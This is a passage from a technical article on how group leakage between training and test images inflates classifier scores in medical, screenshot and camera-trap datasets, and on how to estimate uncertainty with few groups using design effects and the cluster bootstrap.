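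| Retinal scans (Srinivasan) | 45 | Accuracy | 0.899 | 0.603 | 0.296 | 75% |
| Brain scans, Alzheimer's (ADNI) | 200 | Accuracy | 0.952 | 0.665 | 0.288 | 86% |
| Retinal scans (Kermany, version 3) | 5,319 | Accuracy | 0.738 | 0.671 | 0.067 | 20% |
| Breast scans | 45 | Accuracy | 0.978 | 0.935 | 0.043 | 66% |
| Brain-tumour slices | 233 | Balanced accuracy | 0.982 | 0.939 | 0.043 | 70% |
| Leukaemia cells | 73 | AUC | 0.920 | 0.880 | 0.039 | 33% |
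| Photographs of both eyes | 3,332 | AUC | 0.925 | 0.913 | 0.012 | 14% |
| Satellite patches | 128 | AUC | 0.913 | 0.903 | 0.010 | 10% |

In the five datasets with the largest differences, all of a person's images have the same label, so a network can get the label right by recognising the person. In the satellite dataset, by contrast, one scene can contain both changed and unchanged patches. The eye dataset is in between, because 44% of the patients with a disease have it in only one eye, averaged over the seven disease categories.

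The same five datasets also have the hardest tasks, with models reaching at most 67% accuracy on new people, which leaves plenty of room for inflation. The breast scans and tumour slices also have one label per person, and the image-wise split hid most of the errors there too, but the models made few errors to begin with.

The effect of the number of sources is less clear. Reducing OASIS from 200 people to 34 increased the difference, and the small LightOCT network may have been unable to memorise Kermany's thousands of patients. But Srinivasan's collection and the breast collection have 45 people each, and their differences are 30 points and 4 points. The difference can also be large with few images per source. The brain-scan samples had only eight slices per person, while the breast collection has about 410 images.

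It isn't possible to separate these influences with so few datasets, because several usually occur together. The table is therefore a poor basis for correcting an image-wise score. Inflation of four points in a study of tumour slices doesn't justify subtracting four points from the score on another dataset, so a developer has to run the group-wise test.

### No measurement for screenshots

A search of preprints found no direct comparison of random and app-wise splits on screenshots. Zhang and colleagues split Apple's screenshots by app but give no score for a random split. *Efficiency Matters* (2022), which uses screenshots to judge whether an app has finished drawing its screen, also splits by app to avoid leakage. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024) has separate tests for familiar and unfamiliar conditions, but screens in the unfamiliar conditions have fewer elements,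 as the paper notes, so the test images differ.

The other datasets suggest that inflation for a control detector would be well below that for brain scans. Recognising the app doesn't reveal the labels, and Apple's collection has thousands of apps. However, the detector's score of 71.3% on new apps leaves a lot of room for inflation, and its image filters are trained on the screenshots.

At 20 hours per training run on Apple's four graphics processors, five random splits and five app-wise splits would take only 200 hours, or a little over eight days. The results should include a separate score for each type of control, because an average over all thirteen could hide a large difference for the rare ones.

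## Why the gap is sometimes small and how it is misread

Image-wise and group-wise scores can be almost equal even when many test images have near-duplicates in training. When Lobandi and colleagues put the withheld near-duplicates of their hardware photographs back into training, the leakage rate rose from 0 to 0.37, but accuracy on human labels rose by less than 0.1 points. Even on the 3,588 test images that had a duplicate, accuracy rose only from 67.3% to 67.6%, which is within the margin of error.

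The gain was 3.0 points when measured against labels that an AI model had given the same test images. If the whole gain came from the images with duplicates, the gain on those images was about eight points.

### Recalling a wrong label

The same AI model had labelled most of the training images, and it was often wrong, agreeing with the human labels on only 66% of the test images. If it mistakes a network card in a test photograph for a RAID card, which manages a server's drives, it will probably make the same mistake on a resized copy. If that copy is in the training set, the classifier learns to call the card a RAID card and does so again in the test. Its answer is then scored as wrong against the human label but correct against the AI model's label.

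Let r be the share of leaked test images whose duplicate has the same label in training as the test image has in the test. A classifier that recalled every duplicate would get a fraction r of the leaked images right instead of N, so perfect recall would inflate the score by

L·(r − N).

With human test labels, r is about 0.66 and N is 0.673, so even perfect recall would have added nothing. With machine-made test labels, r is close to 1 and N is about 0.71, so perfect recall would have added about 11 points. The measured gain of 3.0 points suggests that the classifier recalled only some of the duplicates. These estimates are rough because the 66% and 71% were measured on the whole test set, not just the leaked images.

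| Training labels | Test labels | Result of recalling a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | Nearly always counts as correct |
| Noisy | Accurate | Counts as correct only if the training label was right |
| Noisy | Noisy, with the same errors | Nearly always counts as correct, even when it is wrong |

The same thing can happen with screenshots. If a labelling program mislabels an app's orange slider as a progress bar on every screen, a detector scores higher on an image-wise split by repeating the mistake.

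The tiny inflation on human labels therefore doesn't show that near-duplicates are harmless, since recalling their training labels would have helped if those labels had been accurate. Nor does a group-wise split make machine-made test labels safe. Even without near-duplicates in training, five classifiers averaged 71.0% on the machine-made labels and 64.4% on the human ones. The difference was about zero when the classifiers trained on 5% of the data and grew to about seven points with all of it, so the extra data mostly taught them to imitate the labelling model. Detecting this requires test labels from another source, such as people.

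The experiment is also limited because Lobandi and colleagues trained the leaky classifier only once and tested only near-duplicates. When they removed every training image from the same web page as a test image, accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The drop may be due to leakage that the near-duplicate groups missed, but the researchers warn against reading much into differences of less than about a point between single runs.

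### Comparing leaked images with clean ones

A poor comparison can also make the inflation in accuracy seem small. Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, first estimated that leakage had raised their accuracy by less than half a point. In the revised paper, they estimate 3 to 8 points.

One study tested whether a small simulated quantum circuit helps a network classify brain scans. Its 7,200 images come from a popular public collection of scans showing three types of tumour and scans with no tumour. Of the 5,400 tumour images, 4,846 are copies from a well-known set of slices from 233 patients, although the collection's curator had announced that this version contained no duplicates. Many slices appear several times, often once in the original orientation and once mirrored.

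The first search for duplicates compared images without mirroring or rotating them and linked 757 of the 1,600 test images to a training image. A second search also tried mirrored and rotated versions and linked 1,269. The researchers then matched images to the original slices from 233 patients to identify which patient each came from. Of the 917 test images from these patients, 915 came from a patient who also had images in the training set.

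They then trained the same models on the same images under two forms of five-fold cross-validation. The first kept only the duplicates from the first search in the same fold. The second did the same for each known patient's images and the duplicates from the second search as well. For each image, they could compare the predictions under the two groupings and check whether the second had removed a related image from the training data.

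| Link to training under the weaker grouping | Points lost, pretrained network left unchanged | Points lost, whole network trained further |
|---|---|---|
| A copy | 3.9 to 9.6 | 3.7 to 4.0 |
| Another image of the same patient | 2.3 to 6.9 | 3.5 to 4.6 |
| No known link | −5.5 to 3.5, average −0.4 | −1.7 to 1.2 |

The unlinked images in the last row serve as a control. If less varied training images had caused the loss, performance on the unlinked images should have fallen too. On average it didn't, so most of the loss must come from the missing copies and patients.

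Duong and colleagues based their first estimate on the collection's own test set, comparing accuracy on leaked images with accuracy on clean ones. One problem was that their first search missed so many links that most of the images it classed as clean were actually leaked. It classed 832 images as clean, but only 87 test images had neither a copy nor a known patient in training. The comparison was therefore mostly between leaked images and other leaked images, so little difference in accuracy would be expected.

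The clean images also came from a different source. Gliomas, a type of brain tumour, made up 74 of the 87, and they came from a collection that had supplied none of the training gliomas. Networks that scored at least 98% on test images with a copy in training classified only 30 to 37% of these 87 correctly. Anyone who attributed that difference to leakage would have reported that it inflated accuracy by more than 60 percentage points. The same method can give an estimate that is far too low or far too high, depending on which images count as clean.

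In one example from Fergus, the comparison would even give the wrong sign. His first classifier scored 88.8% on the test set he had cleared of copies, but about 90% on the stricter set of 1,850 images, where leakage was least likely. Familiar contributors can hardly have made the task harder, so the images in the stricter set were probably easier.

### Leakage and the ranking of models

Researchers often care more about which of two models is better than about their exact scores, and may hope that leakage raises both equally. If it doesn't, the reported difference between models A and B is

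(N_A − N_B) + (inflation of A − inflation of B).

The ranking is wrong whenever the second term has the opposite sign to the first and is larger.

In the brain-scan study, leakage made the quantum circuit look better relative to an ordinary layer of the same width. When the researchers attached each to frozen pretrained networks, the circuit was 4.4 points less accurate than the layer under the weaker grouping and 6.0 points less accurate under the stricter one. They also trained two small networks from scratch, one with the circuit and one with the layer. The stricter grouping lowered the accuracy of the first by 5.2 points and hardly changed that of the second, so the circuit's deficit grew from about three points to 8.3.

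The ranking stayed the same in both cases because the ordinary layer was clearly better. But a leaky test could easily have reversed two models that were two points apart.

### Known and new camera locations

Comparing accuracy at known and new locations has a similar weakness, because the two scores often come from different images. Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, used 47,279 images from 36 locations in Alberta, Canada. Their best network correctly classified 95.6% of test images from locations in its training data and 68.7% of those from new locations.

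The test set for the known locations was a random tenth of the images. The cameras take bursts of five pictures, one second apart, so each test image had four others from its burst, and the chance that none of them was in training was about one in 10,000. The 95.6% score therefore reflects near-duplicates as well as familiar backgrounds. Holding out whole bursts would probably have given a lower score.

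To test on new locations, Schneider and colleagues divided the 36 locations into five parts and held out each part in turn, so every location was tested once. The other test also drew on all 36, so harder locations can explain little of the 27-point drop. They could have explained more if the researchers had held out only one part, because accuracy varied between parts with a standard deviation of 5.7 points.

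Some of the drop has other causes. A few species appeared only at particular locations, and a network can't identify a species that is missing from its training data. The networks also had fewer backgrounds to learn from, since each trained on about 29 locations instead of 36. Schneider and colleagues cite a study with a smaller drop, in which a network was 81.8% accurate at an unseen location. They attribute the better result to training on millions of images with many more backgrounds. That may be correct, but the study tested four species at a single new location, which could have been an easy one.

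*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) used images from 20 camera traps to test networks at locations seen in training and at new ones. The error rate for whole images rose from 19.06% at known locations to 41.04% at new ones. For images cropped to the animal, it rose from 8.14% to 19.56%. Cropping removes most of the background and roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the error rate still more than doubled. Unfamiliar backgrounds are therefore unlikely to be the only problem. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for differences between training and test data, lists light, colour, camera angle and the mix of species as other things that vary between camera traps. *Is conservation AI ready?* adds the animals' posture and objects that partly hide them. Most of these differences remain after cropping.

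Harder locations could matter more here than in Alberta. The researchers chose the locations at random, and the mix of species was similar in both test sets, so the design didn't favour the known locations. But with so few cameras, several difficult locations can end up on the same side of the split by chance. If the new locations were harder by six points, roughly the standard deviation between the five parts in Alberta, that would explain about a quarter of the 22-point gap on whole images. The researchers could have checked this by training a second network on data that included the new locations and comparing the two networks on the same test images.

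### Testing the model before training

Another way to allow for a harder test set is to measure how hard it is for a model that has not yet trained on the collection. Gurbuz and colleagues published the figures needed for this with their screenshots of Linux desktops. Their models must locate the element an instruction refers to, both in new scenes with known apps and in scenes with at least one of the three reserved apps.

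Before training on the collection, Qwen3.5-4B scored 78.56% on the new scenes and 76.11% on the scenes with reserved apps, a gap of 2.45 points that familiarity gained from the collection could not explain. After training, it scored 90.14% and 87.50%, a gap of 2.64 points. Training therefore widened the gap by only 0.19 points, and attributing all 2.64 points to familiarity with an app would overstate its effect.

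Ten other public models, tested without training on the collection, also scored 1.0 to 4.2 points lower on the scenes with reserved apps. These scenes seem to be harder in general. They average 189 labelled elements per screenshot, compared with 125 in the new scenes, probably because a scene with many apps is more likely to include a reserved one.

The researchers trained three more models in the same way. The fourth column of the table shows how much training widened the gap, calculated as the difference between the two gains.

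| Model | Gain on new scenes | Gain with reserved apps | Difference | Difference if errors should fall in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.58 | 11.39 | 0.19 | 1.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 22.37 | 22.27 | 0.10 | 2.3 |
| UI-R1-3B | 46.91 | 48.21 | −1.30 | 3.3 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 72.74 | 70.35 | 2.39 | 4.2 |

For the first two models, the gains on reserved and known apps are almost equal. UI-R1-3B improved more on the reserved apps, and Gemma4-E4B improved more on the known ones. On this measure, familiarity with the apps has no consistent effect.

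The measure assumes that training would add the same number of points to both test sets if all the apps were equally familiar. One could just as well assume that it would remove the same share of errors from both. Training removed 54% of Qwen3.5-4B's errors on the new scenes. If it had also removed 54% on the scenes with reserved apps, the model would have scored 89.0% there instead of 87.5%, which suggests an advantage of 1.5 points for known apps. The last column shows this difference for each model. The difference is always positive, so a small benefit from familiar apps is plausible despite the equal gains in points.

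The second assumption matters most for the models that started badly. Gemma4-E4B pointed to the right element only 16% of the time at first, and when a model fails most of the time, we can't use its scores to tell how much harder one test set is than another.

Crowded screens also complicate the comparison. Training raised Qwen3.5-4B's score by 9.7 points on screens with one app and by 14.3 on screens with four or more. If the scenes with reserved apps are more crowded than the new scenes, training should have helped more on them. In that case, equal gains could hide a disadvantage from unfamiliar apps.

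The reserved apps are also a weak test of how the models perform on new apps. There are only three, and some instructions probably refer to familiar apps on the same screen. If only half of the targets were in reserved apps, the measured difference would be about half the true one. The reserved apps are also publicly available Linux programs, so screenshots of them may have been in the models' pretraining data. That would reduce the difference between known and new apps both before and after training, and the calculation can't correct for it.

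Still, this result comes closest to measuring how much leakage inflates scores on screenshots. It suggests that training on apps that also appear in the test set adds a few points at most in this task, far less than training on the test patients added for the brain scans with one diagnosis per person.

### What governs the size of inflation

In the formula L·(K − N), the leakage rate L depends on the split and the group sizes, and K − N depends on six other factors.

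| Factor | Inflation tends to be larger when | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity within groups | Images of one source are nearly identical | The model can reuse an answer from training |
| Number of groups | There are few sources | Sources are easier to tell apart, and each missing one leaves a larger hole in training |
| Label structure | All images of a source have the same label | Recognising the source is enough to give the right answer |
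| Label noise | Training and test labels have the same errors | The test rewards the model for repeating them |
| Task difficulty | The model does badly on new sources | More wrong answers remain for familiarity to correct |
| Capacity to memorise | The model can fit details of single sources | It learns traits that are useless elsewhere |

These factors can cancel each other out. The hardware photographs included near-duplicates and the task was difficult, which should have led to high inflation, but the training labels were too poor for recall to help. A burst of badger photographs gives a model plenty to recall, but it can't raise the model's score if the model already identifies badgers perfectly at new locations.

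Replacing the test labels can completely change the effect of label noise. No other factor in the table can have its effect change completely while the images, the split and the trained model stay the same. A developer who finds no inflation should therefore check how accurate the training labels are before concluding that the split doesn't matter.

The capacity to memorise is hard to judge from a model's size. The two small networks that Duong and colleagues trained from scratch had almost the same number of adjustable parameters, 375,950 and 375,956, but one scored 5.2 points lower under the stricter grouping while the other lost almost nothing. How a model is trained also matters. Gurbuz and colleagues went through their 200,000 training examples only once and did not update the parts of the models that process the image. Both choices make it harder to memorise the look of particular apps,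 which may partly explain why the gains on known and reserved apps were so similar. A detector that trains all its image filters on the same screenshots dozens of times has far more opportunity to memorise how those apps look.

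## How certain a score is when the test set has few groups

A group-wise split removes the inflation that comes from testing on sources seen in training, but the score still depends on which sources are in the test set. Thousands of test images may come from a few dozen patients or cameras. If several of these are unusually hard, the score will be too low, and labelling more of their images won't correct it. An image-wise split hides this error because it takes test images from nearly every source, so the score changes little from one split to the next.

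### Within-group correlation and the design effect

Score each test image 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's accuracy differs from source to source, and the within-group correlation ρ measures how much. As *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines it, ρ is the between-group share of the total variance,

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²),

where σ_b² is the variance between groups and σ_w² the variance within them. If the model is equally accurate on every app, ρ is 0. If it gets each app either entirely right or entirely wrong, ρ is 1. For an overall accuracy p, the total variance is p(1 − p), so an accuracy of 80% and a ρ of 0.2 mean that the accuracies of individual apps have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points.

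Now take m images from one group. The variance of their total contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, and each covariance is ρ times a variance. The variance of the average is therefore larger than for m independent images by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the number of test images by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent images that would measure accuracy equally well.

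Zhang and colleagues tested Apple's control detector on 5,002 screens. At the collection's average of 19 screens per app, these would come from about 263 apps. Nobody has published ρ for these screens, but if it were 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 18 × 0.2 = 4.6 and the effective sample size about 1,090. The next table gives the 95% margin of error for an accuracy of 80% at other values of ρ.

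| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin of error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,002 | ±1.1 |
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 2,630 | ±1.5 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 1,090 | ±2.4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 500 | ±3.5 |
| 1 | 19 | 263 | ±4.8 |

The effective sample size lies between the number of groups and the number of images. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains this for patients who share a clinic. For a claim about new people, Baygin and colleagues count 600 segments of brain-wave recordings from 30 people as 30 independent units. The number of groups is the safe lower limit, and it is exact only when the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is 1.

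Adding more images from the same sources soon adds little certainty to the score. With 263 apps and a ρ of 0.2, the effective sample size cannot exceed 263 / 0.2, or about 1,300, however many screens each app contributes. Doubling the screens per app would raise it from 1,090 to 1,190, while doubling the number of apps would raise it to 2,170.

Even a tiny ρ matters when groups are large. With 1,000 images per group and a ρ of 0.01, the standard error is 3.3 times what it would be for independent images. The rubbish-sorting collection described earlier has about 780 test frames from four scenes. With a ρ of 0.2, they would give a score about as precise as one from 20 independent frames.

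### Where the formula is rough

The formula assumes groups of equal size. If half the apps had 5 screens and half had 33, the average would still be 19, but the large apps would dominate the score. A common correction replaces m with the average group size weighted by images, Σn_g² / Σn_g, where n_g is the number of images in group g. In this example, the weighted average is about 29, which reduces the effective sample size from 1,090 to 750.

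It also applies to averages, such as accuracy, but not directly to average precision. Apple's average precision for sliders (55.6%) was measured on only 110 sliders. Even for a simple measure like recall, 110 independent sliders would give a margin of about ±9 points at a recall of 60%. If the sliders came from 40 apps with a ρ of 0.5, the margin would be about ±12 points.

There is no single ρ for a dataset, because its value depends on the model, the class and the metric. A developer can estimate it afterwards by working backwards. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* first calculates the design effect, as the variance allowing for groups divided by the variance for a simple random sample, and then

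ρ = (design effect − 1) / (m − 1).

### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap needs neither equal groups nor a value for ρ. It imitates the drawing of a new test set by resampling whole groups from the existing one:

1. Draw groups at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some groups will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep every image of each drawn group, and count the images twice if the group was drawn twice.
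3. Calculate the score on this resample, using the predictions the model has already made.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and sort the scores.
5. Report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits of a 95% interval.

The total number of images varies between resamples, so step 3 has to divide by that resample's total, as *ObGynLongBench* (2026) does for medical cases from patients with different numbers of visits. The method also works for average precision, because step 3 can recalculate any score.

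To compare two models, the developer scores both on the same resamples and records the difference for each one. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) does this with 2,000 resamples of 308 patients. A resample with many difficult patients lowers both models' scores, so most of that variation cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The study still needs its group-wise folds, because resampling patients can't remove leakage from a score.

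For accuracy, there is also a direct formula. If the model gets c_g of the n_g images in group g right and has an overall accuracy of p on n images, the standard error is approximately

(1/n) · √( Σ (c_g − n_g·p)² ),

with the sum over groups. It is a special case of a method from Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, which also covers the F1 score and other measures based on counts of right and wrong answers. They simulated test sets of 50 to 200 groups with 100 to 300 observations each. When the results within a group were all strongly correlated with one another, 95% intervals that ignored the groups often contained the true value only 20 to 40% of the time. Their own intervals contained it 91 to 95% of the time, with the lower figures at 50 groups.

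They also tested whether a classifier's F1 score on phone recordings of 25 people exceeded 0.755, a threshold they chose for illustration. The classifier scored 0.774. Treating every recording as independent gave a standard error of 0.004 and a p-value below 0.001, so the classifier seemed to have passed. Accounting for recordings that came from the same person raised the standard error to 0.020 and the p-value to 0.18.

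Neither method is reliable with very few groups. In the six-app example, the best test set contained only apps B and D, so a bootstrap can only draw B twice, D twice or one of each, and a quarter of its resamples contain no sliders. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) obtained narrow intervals from five datasets but warns that they aren't evidence of a large effective sample. It attributes the narrow intervals to the five datasets happening to give similar results, and a sixth could still be very different.

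These intervals also treat the trained model as fixed, so they show how much its score might change with other test apps, but not how much the model would change if it were trained on other apps.

### Three verdicts on the same camera-trap images

Fergus used the cluster bootstrap to compare his classifiers of British wildlife with DeepFaune v1.5.0, a classifier of European wildlife. The test set had 20,212 images in 5,579 sequences, each a series of frames from one camera. DeepFaune has only a general label for some animals, such as squirrels, so he also scored the models "like for like", accepting the general label as correct.

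On this scoring, DeepFaune was right on 91.4% of the images and Fergus's first classifier on 88.8%. Only DeepFaune was right on 1,436 images, and only the first classifier was right on 918. McNemar's test treats each of these 2,354 disagreements as an independent coin toss, and a fair coin would almost never produce such an uneven split. But if one model misclassifies a deer as a cat in five consecutive frames, the test counts one event as five tosses. It therefore overstates the evidence, and Fergus reports it only as a secondary result.

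He resampled whole sequences, and then whole contributors (the volunteers who uploaded the images). His p-value is twice the share of resamples in which the difference disappears or changes sign.

| Comparison | Difference in points | McNemar's test | Sequences resampled | Contributors resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune over first classifier | 2.6 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.08 |
| DeepFaune over second classifier | 0.8 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.02 | p = 0.53 |
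| The same, with thresholds tuned for the second | 0.5 | p = 0.009 | p = 0.08 | p = 0.70 |
| Second classifier over first | 1.8 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |

The 95% interval for the first difference was 1.8 to 3.3 points with sequences resampled, and −0.2 to 4.6 with contributors resampled. DeepFaune may well be better at new sites, but these data don't establish it, because the second interval includes zero. The difference in the last row remains when contributors are resampled. Fergus built his second classifier by retraining DeepFaune v1.5.0, and it beat the first consistently enough for the result to hold across contributors.

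Contributors are the better unit for a claim about new sites, because sequences from one contributor may share cameras, woods and species. Hong and colleagues also recommend grouping at the highest level at which the groups are independent. Even the intervals for contributors may be too narrow, because Fergus had to treat each sequence with no recorded contributor as a separate group, although some probably came from the same site. These sequences make up 11% of the images.

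The uncertainty also depends heavily on how predictions are scored. When only the exact species counted, DeepFaune's accuracy was 56.5%. Resampling contributors gave an interval of 39.9 to 71.5%, about as wide as 40 independent images would give. With like-for-like scoring, the same predictions had an interval of 90.2 to 92.2%, equivalent to about 3,000 independent images. The likely reason is that DeepFaune can't output "grey squirrel" or "rabbit", so its strict score for each contributor depends on which animals live in that contributor's area.

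Rare classes make averages over classes unstable. The only three muntjac images came from one sequence, and the only three red squirrel images came from another. Each sequence is absent from about 37% of resamples. When either species is present, every model scores zero on it at the strict level. The first classifier's average F1 score was 0.778, near the bottom of its interval of 0.766 to 0.914, because many resamples lacked one or both of its worst classes. The same problem would arise for sliders if only one test app had any.

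### Leaving out one group or a fifth of them

When there are too few people for a separate test set, many medical researchers use cross-validation that leaves out one person at a time, which keeps the most data for training. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, the 2017 exchange described earlier, Varoquaux advises against this and recommends many random splits that each hold out 10 to 20% of the data. A test set of one patient usually contains one diagnosis, so it can't show how well a model separates the sick from the healthy. Little, who disagrees with much else in that debate, also warns that leaving out one subject at a time often gives highly variable estimates.

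Varoquaux objects to pooling the predictions from all folds before scoring them, because the folds aren't independent of each other's training data. This matters little for recall, since pooled recall is the average of the folds' recalls, weighted by the number of sliders in each fold.

The advice is based on experiments by Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*. They used 31 tasks, such as telling from a brain scan whether someone was looking at a face or a house. For each dataset, they estimated accuracy by cross-validation on one half and compared the estimate with the accuracy on the other half. Ten to fifty random splits, each leaving out 20% of the sessions or people, gave better estimates than leaving out each session or person in turn, and took less computation when there were many groups.

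The drawback is that each model trains on less data, such as 24 people instead of 29 when there are 30 in total. The phone-activity results described earlier suggest that the loss would be small in a task like that. With five groups, holding out a fifth of them is the same as holding out one.

Repeated splits don't make up for a small collection. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) describes the error bars from repeated splits as only slightly smaller than those from leave-one-out cross-validation. On the paper's brain scans, the estimated accuracy was at least 10 points too high about one time in twenty, and at least 10 points too low just as often. Even with 100 independent test cases, an accuracy of 75% would have an error of about 7 points either way.

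The spread of scores across folds is too small to use as a margin of error. In Varoquaux's simulations, limits calculated from it were at best 0.7 times as wide as they should have been, because the folds share most of their training data. The spread across repeated training runs has the same limitation, because more runs don't add patients. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026) tests forecasts on 38 series of tumour measurements from 26 patients, and uses repeated runs only to judge how stable training is.

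Having few groups also makes it easier to find a good score by luck. Varoquaux tried almost 50 standard combinations of settings on a brain-scan experiment after reversing the labels in every second session, so that no method should have scored above 50%. With twelve sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%, but with four sessions, one combination reached 71%.

### What to report

Readers can judge the precision of a score only if the developer describes the groups as well as the images.

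| What to state | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| The grouping variable, such as app, patient or camera | Which kind of new source the score is about |
| Groups and images in each set | Whether 5,002 screens come from 260 apps or from 26 |
| Objects of each class in each set, and the groups that contain them | Whether 110 sliders represent a hundred designs or ten |
| The number of splits and the spread of their scores | How much the result depends on the choice of split |
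| The score for each test group, or a chart of them | Whether an average of 80% hides apps on which the detector fails |
| An interval, and the unit resampled to obtain it | How much the score might change with other sources |

The developer should also state whether the score is averaged over images or over apps. Averaging over images gives an app with 40 screens four times the weight of an app with ten, while averaging over apps weights them equally. If a class occurs in only one test group, it is better to say so than to give an interval for its score.

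Published scores for each group also let other developers estimate ρ and plan their own test sets. At an accuracy of 80% and a ρ of 0.2, a margin of ±2 points requires about 7,070 screens if they come from 372 apps with 19 screens each, but only about 2,770 if they come from 553 apps with five screens each. A team that pays for every labelled screen therefore spends less on labelling if it uses more apps and fewer screens from each.
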